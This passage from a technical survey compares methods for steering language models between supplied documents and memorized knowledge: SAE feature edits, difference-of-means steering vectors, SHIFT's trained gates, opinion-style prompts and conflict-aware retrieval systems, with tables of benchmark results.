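| Model | Unedited | SpARE, settings from NQ-Swap / MacNoise | KPI, settings from NQ-Swap / MacNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.7 | 22.4 / 20.0 | 58.1 / 61.2 |
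| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 13.1 / 11.1 | 60.9 / 60.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.0 | 50.6 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 61.4 |

KPI improves the score in every case by 6 to 13 points, far less than on the selected failures. SpARE's settings cut the scores of both Llama models by more than half. An edit strong enough to flip a one-word answer on one dataset can therefore badly damage answers on another, and the smaller feature set carries over much better.

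### Which models have usable SAEs

Both methods need an SAE for each layer they edit. Zhao and colleagues trained their own for Llama-2-7B on 10 billion tokens of text, which took about 300 hours per layer on a high-end GPU, or some 1,200 hours for the four layers they edited. At that rate, training SAEs for the 19 layers that KPI searched in Gemma would take 5,700 hours. Zhang and colleagues found no suitable SAEs for models of 70 billion parameters or more, because the public ones cover only a few layers and KPI needs consecutive layers to trace one feature's effect on another. Every SAE result here comes from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

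The success of these edits seems to depend on the quality of the SAE. On NQ-Swap, both methods convert far fewer answers in Llama-3.1-8B than in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Individual Llama-3.1 features also lose strength on NQ-Swap, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of that model's SAEs. The high reconstruction errors in *MemToC* for Llama 3.1 fit this explanation, but confirming it would require comparing two SAEs of different quality on the same model and layers, which nobody has done.

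The tasks tested are just as narrow. Zhao and colleagues say they don't know whether SpARE works on multi-hop questions or long answers, and an edit at the last position of the prompt acts most directly on the first token of the answer. Varlamov and colleagues applied SpARE's method to tool outputs in Gemma. In cases where the model had answered from memory, the method raised agreement with the tool from 3% to 28%, but steering the other way restored few memorized answers. The test used only 40 cases per direction, from an early version of their benchmark. The larger SpARE experiments show the same imbalance, so for now SAE edits look more useful for making a model follow a document than for making it rely on memory instead.

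## Experiments that add a single direction or a trained gate

Adding one fixed vector to the residual stream takes much less compute than editing SAE features. KPI's results suggest that one vector could be enough, since the direction of one strong feature produced much of its steering effect. Two groups have built such a vector by averaging activations, without an autoencoder. Another group trained small gates that adjust each layer according to the prompt, because a fixed vector pushes every answer the same way.

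### A vector made from two averages

The usual recipe starts with many pairs of prompts. In each pair, one version brings out the wanted behaviour and the other doesn't. The researcher records the activation at the last token of each version and averages the differences:

$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_i^{(l)} - b_i^{(l)}\big), \qquad x' = x + m\,v^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ and $b_i^{(l)}$ are the activations at layer $l$ for the two versions of prompt $i$, and $v^{(l)}$ is the *difference-of-means vector*. To steer the model, the researcher multiplies $v^{(l)}$ by a strength $m$ and adds the result to the activation $x$ at the same layer.

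Suppose activations have three entries and there are two questions. The first question gives (3, 5, 1) in the wanted version and (1, 5, 2) in the other. The second gives (5, −2, 0) and (1, −2, 1). The differences are (2, 0, −1) and (4, 0, −1), and their average is (3, 0, −1). The middle entry depends on the question but not on the version, so it cancels. Steering the activation (1, 4, 2) with $m = 2$ adds twice this average, which gives (7, 4, 0).

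Averaging removes what the two versions share but keeps every consistent difference between them. If only one version contains a document, the vector will partly represent the presence of a document, even if the researcher meant it to represent something else.

### How ContextFocus builds its vector

Anand and colleagues built the ContextFocus vector from two versions of each of 1,501 NQ-Swap items. The wanted version contains the question, the passage and an instruction to answer from the provided context, while the other contains only the question. They drew each item's instruction at random from 20 phrasings so that the vector would not depend on one wording. In one item, the question asks who played Mike Stivic in *All in the Family*, and the passage names Mirai Nagasu instead of Rob Reiner.

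To choose a layer, they added the vector with a multiplier of 2 at each layer in turn and counted how often the model gave the document's answer on 200 held-out questions. The best layers were 13 for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 for Mistral-7B and 32 for Llama-3.1-70B. They then added the vector at that layer only, to every token after the prompt, whereas SpARE and KPI change only the last position of the prompt. An edit that started after the prompt would leave the first word of the answer unchanged, because the model predicts it from the last prompt position. Steering does change first words in the published examples, so the edit presumably covers that position too.

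On the single-hop part of ConFiQA, steering raised the share of answers that followed the document from 35.3% to 70.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 47.3% to 65.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. These gains are in addition to any effect of the instruction already in the test prompt.

The vector needs little data. Anand and colleagues also built vectors from ConFiQA's own training questions, and one made from 1,500 examples pointed in almost exactly the same direction as one made from 13,500 (cosine 0.9999). Building the smaller one took 0.22 hours on one GPU. But the ConFiQA vectors reached only about 55% on single-hop questions, compared with 70.9% for the vector built from NQ-Swap. The gap is surprising because the ConFiQA vectors were built from the benchmark's own questions, and the reason for it isn't clear. The source of the examples seems to matter much more than their number.

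### What the instruction and the document contribute

Anand and colleagues split the vector to see which part does the work. Write $h(\cdot)$ for the average activation on a kind of prompt, with $s$ for the instruction, $c$ for the document and $q$ for the question:

$$v_{\text{doc}} = h(c,q) - h(q), \qquad v_{\text{inst}} = h(s,c,q) - h(c,q), \qquad v_{\text{both}} = h(s,c,q) - h(q)$$

They tested each vector on NQ-Swap with Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are percentages of answers.

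| Vector | Document's answer | Memorized answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 22.8 |
| Document only | 67.0 | 11.4 |
| Instruction only | 64.0 | 18.1 |
| Both (ContextFocus) | 75.4 | 8.0 |

They conclude that the document and instruction work best when the vector contrasts them jointly. The formulas suggest that this is because the combined vector is exactly the sum of the other two, so at the same multiplier it pushes with both at once. The gains are also nearly additive. The document vector gained 11.5 points and the instruction vector 8.5, for a sum of 20.0, while the combined vector gained 19.9. A fairer test would scale the three vectors to the same length, or tune a multiplier for each, to show whether the combination has a better direction or only a larger effect.

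The document vector halved the share of memorized answers, while the instruction vector cut it by only a fifth. Much of the instruction vector's gain must therefore come from questions where the unsteered model gave neither the memorized answer nor the document's.

### How strong the push can be

Anand and colleagues tested different multipliers on 1,000 single-hop ConFiQA questions. They also measured how often the output looped, by looking for sequences of one to three tokens that repeat immediately. The last column gives the share of outputs above their threshold for visible repetition. All figures are percentages.

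| Multiplier | Document's answer | Memorized answer | Other answers | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 30.4 | 33.5 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 7.5 | 21.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 36.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 70.7 | 52.9 |

The model follows the document more often as the multiplier rises to 2, then far less often beyond that. A separate sweep on 737 NQ-Swap questions also peaked at 2. The model gives the memorized answer less often as the multiplier increases, so the memorization ratio is slightly lower at 3 (9.3%) than at 2 (9.6%). But at 3 the model answers far fewer questions correctly from the document, so tuning the multiplier on that ratio alone would select a setting that damages the model.

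Repetition affects only 4% of outputs at a multiplier of 3, so it can't explain most of the 13.5-point drop in the share of document answers. Truncation probably explains more of it. When asked who runs Starbucks and given a passage naming Brian Niccol, the unsteered model answered Kevin Johnson. The steered model answered "Brian Niccol" at multipliers of 1 and 2, but at 3 it wrote "Brian Nic" and stopped. That output follows the passage but fails a string match. Even at 2, answers average only 15.6 tokens across ConFiQA, compared with 31.2 without steering.

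In another example, the document doesn't contain the answer, because it describes the first Harry Potter book and the question asks about a prophecy in the fifth. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B retold the plot from memory. At steering strengths 1 and 2 it answered that the text mentions no prophecy, and at 3 it got stuck repeating "mother's". The vector seems to make the model keep to the text, and not just copy names from it, though this is a single example.

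One limitation Anand and colleagues list is that the same multiplier applies to every prompt. Stronger steering would help with some questions but break the answers to others.

### One direction with two signs

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues built a vector that can push toward either source. They used questions that the model answered correctly on its own, in the original wording and four paraphrases, but answered with the false value after reading a conflicting passage. These are cases where the model clearly knows the fact and clearly followed the document. The vector subtracts the average activation with the passage from the average with the question alone:

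$$v = \bar h(q) - \bar h(c,q), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward memory and a negative one toward the document. With the sign reversed, this is the same contrast as the document-only vector in the ContextFocus ablation, but Lou and colleagues apply the vector only at the last token of the prompt and choose the layer from the activations instead of from test scores.

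Their rule, mentioned earlier, picks the layer where the document turns the activation furthest. This is the layer with the lowest cosine similarity between the two averages:

$$s = \frac{\bar h(q)\cdot \bar h(c,q)}{\lVert \bar h(q)\rVert\,\lVert \bar h(c,q)\rVert}$$

They exclude the final layer, where a difference may only reflect the word the model is about to produce. Their rule gave layer 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and 21 for Qwen3-8B. When they also steered at each of the other layers, the results broadly followed the similarity curve. These layers differ somewhat from those Anand and colleagues chose with a sweep, which were 13 for Llama-3.1-8B and 11 for Mistral-7B.

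Setting $\alpha = 1$ moves the average prompt with a document to where the average prompt without one lies. Values above 1 move it past that point, into a region that ordinary prompts may never reach.

Lou and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on NQ-Swap and MacNoise. As $\alpha$ increased, the share of memorized answers rose and the share of document answers fell, fairly smoothly, in all four models. Some answers passed through an intermediate stage. For example, Llama was asked when the first Ninja Turtles came out and given a passage that said 1999. As $\alpha$ increased, it answered 1999, then said that the first comic appeared in 1984, not 1999, and finally answered just 1984. Other answers never switched. When a passage placed George V Coast, which is in Antarctica, in Africa, Llama still answered "Africa" at $\alpha = 3$.

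At the strengths Lou and colleagues selected, memorized answers on NQ-Swap rose from 33.7% to 56.8% for Llama and from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma. Document answers rose from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama and from 52.6% to 65.4% for Gemma. Memorized answers rose more than document answers in three of the four models, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found with SpARE. This is probably because Lou and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer without a passage. When they ran SpARE on the same questions, it also raised memorized answers more in the same three models, which supports the idea that missing knowledge limited SpARE in its original tests.

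Steering toward the document had the least effect when the document was already persuasive. Lou and colleagues varied the strength of the conflicting context on a scale from 1 to 8. At strength 1, steering raised the share of Llama's answers that followed the document from 49.4% to 55.5%. At strength 8, it raised that share only from 73.5% to 74.8%.

### Transfer to other formats, facts and datasets

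A vector learned from one dataset might only capture that dataset's phrasing, so Lou and colleagues tested for this in several ways. ParaConflict, a set of synthetic conflicts, pairs each fact with one false sentence and a coherent false paragraph. A vector learned from sentences such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of football" also changed the answers when the model read a paragraph about his football career. They also learned separate vectors from six relations in CounterFact, a set of edited facts. The relations included citizenship, religion and sport, and each vector had some effect on the other relations.

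The largest test applied the NQ-Swap vector to four other datasets. The table gives the percentage of answers from the target source before and after steering. MemoTrap prompts contain an instruction instead of a document, so the last row gives the percentage of endings that followed the instruction.

| Test | Target | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacNoise | Memory | 46.2 → 60.0 | 45.5 → 77.6 | 50.4 → 56.4 | 51.0 → 61.6 |
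| ParaConflict | Memory | 15.8 → 83.9 | 27.6 → 92.8 | 2.4 → 27.4 | 3.4 → 21.4 |
| CounterFact | Memory | 35.7 → 38.9 | 48.0 → 76.8 | 26.3 → 39.8 | 32.4 → 45.5 |
| MemoTrap | Memory | 66.7 → 75.4 | 76.1 → 78.8 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 70.3 → 83.5 |
| MacNoise | Document | 27.0 → 34.1 | 25.6 → 43.0 | 22.6 → 33.7 | 23.8 → 45.0 |
| ParaConflict | Document | 81.4 → 90.8 | 70.4 → 92.8 | 95.8 → 96.5 | 92.9 → 94.7 |
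| CounterFact | Document | 60.0 → 60.7 | 48.1 → 73.3 | 67.1 → 72.7 | 65.2 → 71.9 |
| MemoTrap | Instruction | 30.0 → 53.3 | 16.2 → 20.2 | 5.3 → 13.4 | 27.5 → 48.4 |

Every score rises, with gains ranging from less than 1 point to 68 points. The direction carries over, but how well depends heavily on the model and dataset.

It is less clear how Lou and colleagues chose the strengths behind these results. They say they chose them on NQ-Swap alone, and a single choice would give the same strength for every dataset. But in a separate check with Llama, the selected strengths toward memory are 1.6 for MacNoise, 2.8 for MemoTrap and 3.0 for CounterFact.

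Stronger steering also leaves fewer valid outputs in that check. On MacNoise the number falls from 1,047 without steering to 749 at $\alpha = 1.6$ and 159 at $\alpha = 2$. The scores count only valid outputs, and it isn't clear what makes an output invalid. At $\alpha = 1.6$ the memorized answer appears in 72.4% of valid outputs, compared with 46.7% without steering, but the figure would be 51.8% if invalid outputs counted as misses. By the same calculation, steering toward memory would slightly lower the score on MemoTrap, from 67.0% to 63.8%, and on CounterFact, from 36.1% to 34.9%. Only ParaConflict would keep almost all of its gain toward memory, rising from 15.9% to 84.4%.

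This is the strictest way to count, and some of the dropped outputs may have contained correct answers. But the pattern resembles the collapse that Anand and colleagues saw at high multipliers. The transfer scores in the table above are lower than those in the check, so Lou and colleagues may have counted differently there.

### Document, instruction or choice between sources

A vector can change which source the model uses without representing a choice between sources. Both groups compared prompts that contain a document with prompts that don't, so their vectors may mostly represent the presence of a document. The ContextFocus vector also includes the effect of an instruction.

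Lou and colleagues used two control vectors to test the effect of a document's presence without a conflict with memory. Both keep the question-only average, but one replaces the conflicting passage with a passage that agrees with the model's memory, and the other replaces it with an irrelevant passage from the next NQ-Swap item. The table shows the gain over the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points.

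| Test | Target | Conflicting document | Agreeing document | Irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | Memory | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
| MacNoise | Memory | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| MemoTrap | Memory | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |
| CounterFact | Memory | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |
| ParaConflict | Document | +14.8 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| MacNoise | Document | +17.1 | +3.8 | +6.6 |
| MemoTrap | Instruction | +27.3 | +20.2 | +17.8 |
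| CounterFact | Document | +3.3 | −3.2 | −5.7 |

The conflict vector outperforms the controls in every row, and Lou and colleagues take this as evidence that it captures more than general sensitivity to context. That is fair, but averaged over the four tests, the controls still produce about 70% of the conflict vector's gain toward memory and slightly more than a third of its gain toward context. These scores are close to those in the check that counted only valid outputs, so they may have the same problem.

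The way the vector works may explain the asymmetry, though this is an inference that nobody has tested directly. Adding the vector with a positive sign moves the activation toward the state the model is in when it has only a question and answers from memory. A vector built from any document could do this. Subtracting the vector moves the activation toward the state the model is in when it has a document. The prompt already contains one, so a vector built from an irrelevant passage adds little.

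The angles between the vectors support the same conclusion. The conflict vector has a cosine of 0.899 with the agreeing-document vector and 0.879 with the irrelevant-document vector, and the two controls have a cosine of 0.875 with each other. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0. A cosine of 0.899 means that about 81% of the conflict vector's squared length lies along the agreeing-document vector, leaving 19% for whatever is specific to conflict. That remainder may still matter a great deal, since the two vectors affect document-following quite differently.

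The cleanest test would compare conflicting with agreeing documents directly:

$$v_{\text{choice}} = \bar h(c_{\text{agree}}, q) - \bar h(c_{\text{conflict}}, q)$$

Both prompts contain a document on the same subject, so the effect of its presence cancels out. Lou and colleagues describe this contrast among the directions they built, but report steering scores only for the three that use the question alone. There is some reason to expect a usable signal, because Gao, Zhang and colleagues found in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* that a linear boundary can separate a model's internal states when its knowledge conflicts with the context from its states when the two agree. Like the probe results of Zhao and colleagues, this evidence is only correlational.

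Anand and colleagues built a multiple-choice vector for comparison that comes closer to isolating the choice between sources. The two prompts it contrasts contain the same passage and question, followed by two options, one beginning "According to the context" and the other "Notwithstanding the context". The prompts differ only in the final letter, A or B, which commits the model to one option, and each letter stands for the document's answer half the time. This vector raised the share of document answers on NQ-Swap from 55.5% to 69.5%, below ContextFocus (75.4%) but slightly above the document-only vector (67.0%). A contrast between prompts with identical documents can therefore steer the model about as well as one built on the presence of a document. However, the options state an attitude to the context, so the contrast mixes the choice between sources with something like obedience to an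 instruction.

This evidence suggests that these vectors reflect a mixture of the presence of a document, an instruction to use it and the choice between sources. The mixture may help explain why Lou and colleagues' direction transferred widely while Shih and colleagues' credibility directions did not. Nearly every test puts a document in the prompt, so a vector that partly represents the presence of text to use would have some effect on those tests.

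### SHIFT trains gates instead of adding a vector

A fixed vector can't tell a reliable document from a false one. Someone has to choose the sign and strength in advance. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift*, a different group from the one behind JuICE, let the model's own activations set the size of the change. Their method, SHIFT, leaves all the original weights frozen and attaches a small gate to the feed-forward block in every layer. The gate computes one number for each token:

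$$g = \lambda\,\sigma\big(w^\top h + b\big), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + g \cdot \mathrm{FFN}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream just before the block, $w$ and $b$ are the gate's only trained parameters, and $\lambda$ is 2, so the gate $g$ lies between 0 and 2. The formula leaves out the block's normalization of its input. If $w^\top h + b$ is −1, the gate is 0.54 and the block contributes about half its usual amount; if $w^\top h + b$ is +1, the gate is 1.46. Training starts with $w$ and $b$ at zero, so every gate starts at exactly 1 and the model is initially unchanged.

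The vector $w$ is also a single direction in the residual stream, but SHIFT uses it to read the activation instead of adding it to the activation. SHIFT gates the feed-forward blocks because researchers have traced much of a model's memorized knowledge to them. Earlier methods weakened selected blocks by a fixed amount, while a gate can weaken a block on one prompt and strengthen it on another.

SHIFT's gates for Llama-3.1-8B have 131,104 trained parameters in total, or 0.0016% of the model. The model has 32 layers and an activation vector of 4,096 numbers, and SHIFT trains 4,097 parameters per layer.

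### How SHIFT learns when to intervene

Li and colleagues trained the gates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method:

1. The gated model writes several responses to the same question and passage.
2. A reward scores each response on its format and on whether its answer is faithful.
3. Training makes responses that scored above the rest of their group more likely, and the others less likely.
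4. Two penalties limit the change. One keeps the model's predictions close to those of the frozen original, and the other keeps $w$ and $b$ small, so the gates stay near 1.

The table compares SHIFT's gated model with the unmodified one on ordinary reading and trivia questions, averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Both models are given the passage. In the last column, a response is correct if it contains the right answer anywhere.

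| Model | Trained parameters | Exact match (%) | Contains the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28,700 | 44.8 → 55.3 | 57.4 → 67.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57,400 | 51.2 → 59.5 | 65.2 → 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 147,500 | 66.9 → 68.6 | 80.2 → 82.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32,800 | 17.4 → 41.5 | 25.8 → 60.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86,000 | 61.5 → 68.2 | 77.0 → 77.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,100 | 61.6 → 63.8 | 78.8 → 81.0 |

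SHIFT helps small models a lot but improves 8-billion-parameter models by only about 2 points. Part of the gain can come from better-formatted answers, which part of the reward encourages. With Llama-3.2-3B, exact match rose by 6.7 points but the share of responses containing the right answer rose by only 0.6 points, so the gates mostly taught that model to answer in the expected form. With Llama-3.2-1B, that share more than doubled, which formatting can't explain.

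On six question sets with Qwen3-8B, SHIFT averaged 62.7% by exact match, compared with 61.4% for the unmodified model and 62.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues didn't compare SHIFT with an added vector. Across the six models, the gates lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge covering 57 subjects, by only 0.01 to 0.94 points.

The ablations suggest that the gain for larger models is fragile. On Natural Questions, the unmodified Qwen3-8B included the right answer 67.4% of the time, and with SHIFT it did so 70.2% of the time. Li and colleagues then changed one component at a time. They replaced the gates with a standard fine-tuning adapter with the same number of parameters, trained the gates on example answers instead of with GRPO, removed the penalty that keeps the gates near 1, or removed the faithfulness reward. These versions scored between 66.4%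 and 67.8%, about the same as the unmodified model. Either all the components are necessary, or a gain of under 3 points is easy to lose.

### Whether the gates recognise a bad document

Li and colleagues argue that the gates learn to distinguish conflicts where the model's memory is right from those where the document is right. They collected 444 cases of the first kind and 756 of the second. A linear classifier using the gate values in Qwen3-8B told the two kinds apart with an AUC of 0.832, compared with 0.500 for the untrained gates. That comparison shows little, because every gate starts at 1 and so gives the classifier nothing to learn from. A better baseline would be the same classifier applied directly to the residual stream, which may already contain the distinction.

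In one worked example of the intended behaviour, a passage correctly named Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy as the winners of the 1994 Turing Award, and SHIFT followed it over the model's mistaken memory. In another, a passage claimed that Mike Pompeo was US National Security Adviser from 2018 to 2019. The unmodified model answered Pompeo, while SHIFT answered John Bolton and noted that the passage conflicted with well-established knowledge.

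The second answer is factual but unfaithful, which makes SHIFT's results on ConFiQA hard to interpret, because the faithful answer in that benchmark is always the planted falsehood. Li and colleagues count higher ConFiQA scores as a success, and they report that SHIFT improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 6.3% in exact match with Qwen3-8B on questions that link several facts. A model that had generally learned to reject false documents should do worse on that test. The gates may react to how plausible a particular falsehood is, or the Bolton answer may be unusual. Reporting how often SHIFT follows true and false passages separately, on questions where the model's memory is known, would show which explanation is right.

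## Instructions and fine-tuning that favour the supplied text

Vectors and gates work only if a developer can access a model's activations, but anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it to use the document. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights only during training, and the trained model then runs at its normal speed. The results of prompting and fine-tuning depend heavily on the examples in the prompt or the training data.

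### Asking what Bob said

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, put the same passage and question into five different prompts:

| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | *passage* *question*? |
| Attributed | *passage* *question* based on the given text? |
| Instruction | Read the given information and answer the corresponding question. *passage* *question*? |
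| Opinion | Bob said, "*passage*" *question* in Bob's opinion? |
| Opinion and instruction | The instruction, then: Bob said, "*passage*" *question* in Bob's opinion based on the given text? |

A language model proposed candidate instructions based on a few solved examples, and the one that scored best on development questions was kept.

One test passage names Bosco, instead of Lady Gaga, as the headliner of the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model with 175 billion parameters, answered "Lady Gaga" to the plain, attributed and instruction prompts, but "Bosco" to both prompts that mention Bob.

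The table gives results, in percent, on Natural Questions with swapped answers. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions the model could answer correctly without a passage, and checked whether the response contained each answer.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, document's answer | GPT-3.5, memorized answer | Llama-2-7B-chat, document's answer | Llama-2-7B-chat, memorized answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59.0 | 32.1 | 50.8 | 40.9 |
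| Attributed | 71.9 | 14.4 | 66.2 | 23.8 |
| Instruction | 74.2 | 16.0 | 77.7 | 19.7 |
| Opinion | 79.4 | 9.8 | 74.6 | 14.6 |
| Opinion and instruction | 79.1 | 7.9 | 77.8 | 13.9 |

Mentioning the text at all helps a great deal. For Llama 2, adding Bob to the instruction does not change the share of document answers but mainly removes memorized ones. The prompts help much less with relation extraction, where the model must choose how two names in a sentence are related. The combined prompt raises document answers on this task from 73.9% to 79.4% for GPT-3.5 and from 15.3% to 21.6% for Llama 2.

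In the same experiments, the memorization ratio generally fell as OpenAI's models grew from 0.3 to 175 billion parameters, on questions that each model could answer without a passage. On the full set of questions the ratio rose, because larger models had memorized more answers. The largest could answer 2,773 of the questions without a passage and the smallest 121. This difference may explain part of why Longpre and colleagues and Bi and colleagues found larger models less faithful to the passage, since neither group checked what each model could answer without one.

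### Reporting a claim or accepting it

Zhou and colleagues reason that a factual question has one right answer, which a model can supply from memory, while a question about someone's opinion requires reading what that person said. The opinion form may also help because developers train chat models to avoid false statements. "Bosco" is a false answer to the question of who headlined the show but a true answer to the question of who headlined it in Bob's opinion, so the model can follow the passage without asserting anything that contradicts its memory.

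If that is what happens, the opinion form makes the model report what the document says but doesn't make it trust the document. The answer to a single lookup is the same either way, but answers can differ when the model has to use the fact. For example, if a user supplies the passage about Brian Niccol and asks for a letter to the head of Starbucks, a model that has only reported Bob's opinion could still address the letter to Laxman Narasimhan. Zhou and colleagues didn't test questions that need further reasoning from the changed fact.

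Bi and colleagues ran the combined prompt on such questions as a baseline for their own method. On the part of ConFiQA where every linked fact is false, it raised document answers by 12 to 21 points for Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, so those models could at least reason within Bob's account. Llama-3-8B's document answers fell from 21.7% to 13.0%. On single-hop questions, the same prompt cut Llama-3-8B's memorized answers from 44.3% to 30.3% without increasing its document answers, which fell from 35.8% to 32.7%. The remaining answers rose from about 20% to 37%.

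An experiment on irrelevant documents also fits the reporting account. Zhou and colleagues took 113 news questions, 50 of them with retrieved documents that didn't contain the answer, and added "I don't know" to the choices. GPT-3.5 chose it for 30.6% of the unanswerable questions with the plain prompt and 87.8% with the combined prompt. If Bob never mentioned the matter, "I don't know" is the natural reply to a question about his opinion, whatever the model remembers. The combined prompt can make a smaller model too cautious. When Llama 2 also saw three worked examples, the combined prompt raised its score on unanswerable questions from 69.4% to 91.8% but lowered its score on answerable ones from 56.5% to 43.5%.

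For many uses, reporting is better, because a reader who learns what the document claims can still judge the document. But a high score with an opinion prompt shows that a model can report what a text claims even when its memory disagrees, and gives little evidence about whether it would act on that claim. A test could ask a follow-up question that depends on the changed fact and does not mention Bob.

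### Worked examples in the prompt

A prompt can also include examples of answering from the document. Zhou and colleagues put up to 16 demonstrations before each question, choosing those most similar to it. One version used ordinary passages, and the other used passages in which the original answer had been replaced and the replacement was marked as correct. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the document with the plain prompt.

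| Model and task | No demonstrations | Ordinary | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 59.0 | 43.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Natural Questions | 50.8 | 56.7 | 84.4 |
| GPT-3.5, relation extraction | 73.9 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, relation extraction | 15.3 | 27.6 | 76.3 |

On Natural Questions, even the plain prompt with swapped demonstrations beats the best wording without demonstrations. Adding the opinion and instruction wording brings GPT-3.5 to 90.9%, with a memorization ratio of 3.0%.

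Ordinary demonstrations made GPT-3.5 worse by almost 16 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because most Natural Questions items are about world facts. A model can answer the demonstrations without their passages, so they may teach it that the passage is optional. The swapped demonstrations were made by the same procedure as the test questions, so a model might learn from them to pick the name that fits its passage badly, which would not help with a well-written update.

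### Prompts that depend on the conflict

Later systems try to detect conflicts before deciding what to tell the model. *FaithfulRAG* (2025), as Gao and colleagues describe it, splits the retrieved evidence into separate factual claims and has the model think through any inconsistencies before it answers. In the Starbucks passage, for example, the claim that Niccol is chief executive would conflict with the model's memory, but the claim that Starbucks sells coffee would not. The model can then reason about the disputed claim without having to accept or reject the whole passage.

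*FaithfulRAG*'s reported scores are high for models of this size. It reached 81.7% on FaithEval with Mistral-7B, 8.5 points above the best competing method, and 86.3% on SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B, 9.3 points above. If the 81.7% covers all three kinds of FaithEval question, only part of it reflects how the method handles conflicts between the document and the model's memory.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) checks the documents against each other. Five retrieved documents make ten pairs, and asking a language model about every pair takes a lot of compute. A small classifier therefore reads a numerical summary of each pair and labels it as a factual, temporal or opinion conflict, or no conflict. The system sends a pair to a language model only when the classifier's confidence is below 0.7. It then applies a strategy suited to the type of conflict and annotates the answer. A temporal conflict calls for the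 newer document, for example, while a conflict of opinion may call for reporting both.

A *soft prompt* is a set of vectors that training adjusts directly, placed where the vectors for ordinary tokens would go. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) puts such vectors in front of the input together with conflict signals. These signals include a similarity score between the facts in the question and the facts in the passage, which gives the model a measure of how much they disagree.

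The theory in *Seeing through the Conflict* shows how much such systems depend on their detector. Let $\rho$ be the chance that retrieval returns a bad document, $\alpha$ the chance that the detector misses it, and $\gamma$ the chance of a false alarm. The extra error then has a ceiling with two parts. Missed conflicts contribute up to $\rho\alpha$. The special handling of conflicts adds its own errors on the share of questions where the detector fires, which is

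$$\rho(1-\alpha) + (1-\rho)\gamma$$

If 30% of questions come with bad documents, and a conflict detector misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, missed conflicts could add up to 6 percentage points of error. The special handling would apply to 31% of questions, and nearly a quarter of those would not need it.

### Why reliance on the document rises and then falls in training

A prompt can only draw out behaviour that the model learned in training. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by *instruction tuning*, training it on many requests paired with good responses. Many of those requests include a document or table, so one would expect instruction tuning to make a model follow supplied text more.

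Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that instruction tuning makes models favour the supplied text only at first. They trained Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction sets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, and tested the models repeatedly during training. To test conflicts between supplied text and memorized knowledge, they used biographies of 500 real people with swapped details, 400 questions about invented world events, and the altered proverbs of MemoTrap.

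During fine-tuning on TULU, Llama 2's accuracy on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90% and then gradually declined. On the proverbs it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Reliance on the context often peaked well before the model had seen all the training data once, while average scores on ordinary tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading kept improving long after the peak. Explicitly telling the model to prefer the context didn't remove the drop.

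Goyal and colleagues then tested possible causes, mostly with Llama-2-7B and Alpaca:

| Change to the training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove examples that name countries or capitals, then test on capitals | Reliance still drops |
| Keep only examples that come with a context, about 30% of the data | Reliance still drops |
| Train on SQuAD, where the passage always contains the answer | Reliance still drops |
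| Remove the 25% of context examples whose answers the model finds easiest to predict without the context | Reliance barely drops |

The last row points to the cause. Some training examples are *context-critical*, meaning the model can't produce the answer without the text, such as a question about which instrument someone called Emmy played. Others are redundant. If the passage says that Einstein played the violin, the model may already know this and answer correctly without reading the passage.

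They explain the timing with a transformer that has one layer and one attention head. Its input is a context token $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The scores for the next token are

$$f = \sigma_c\,v(c) + \sigma_s\,v(s) + \sigma_r\,v(r)$$

where each $\sigma$ is the attention paid to a token and each $v$ is the list of scores that the token contributes. The context pushes toward copying "Bangkok", while the subject pushes toward whatever the model remembers about Thailand. If the context names Chiang Mai instead, the two push toward different answers, and the balance between $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ decides the outcome.

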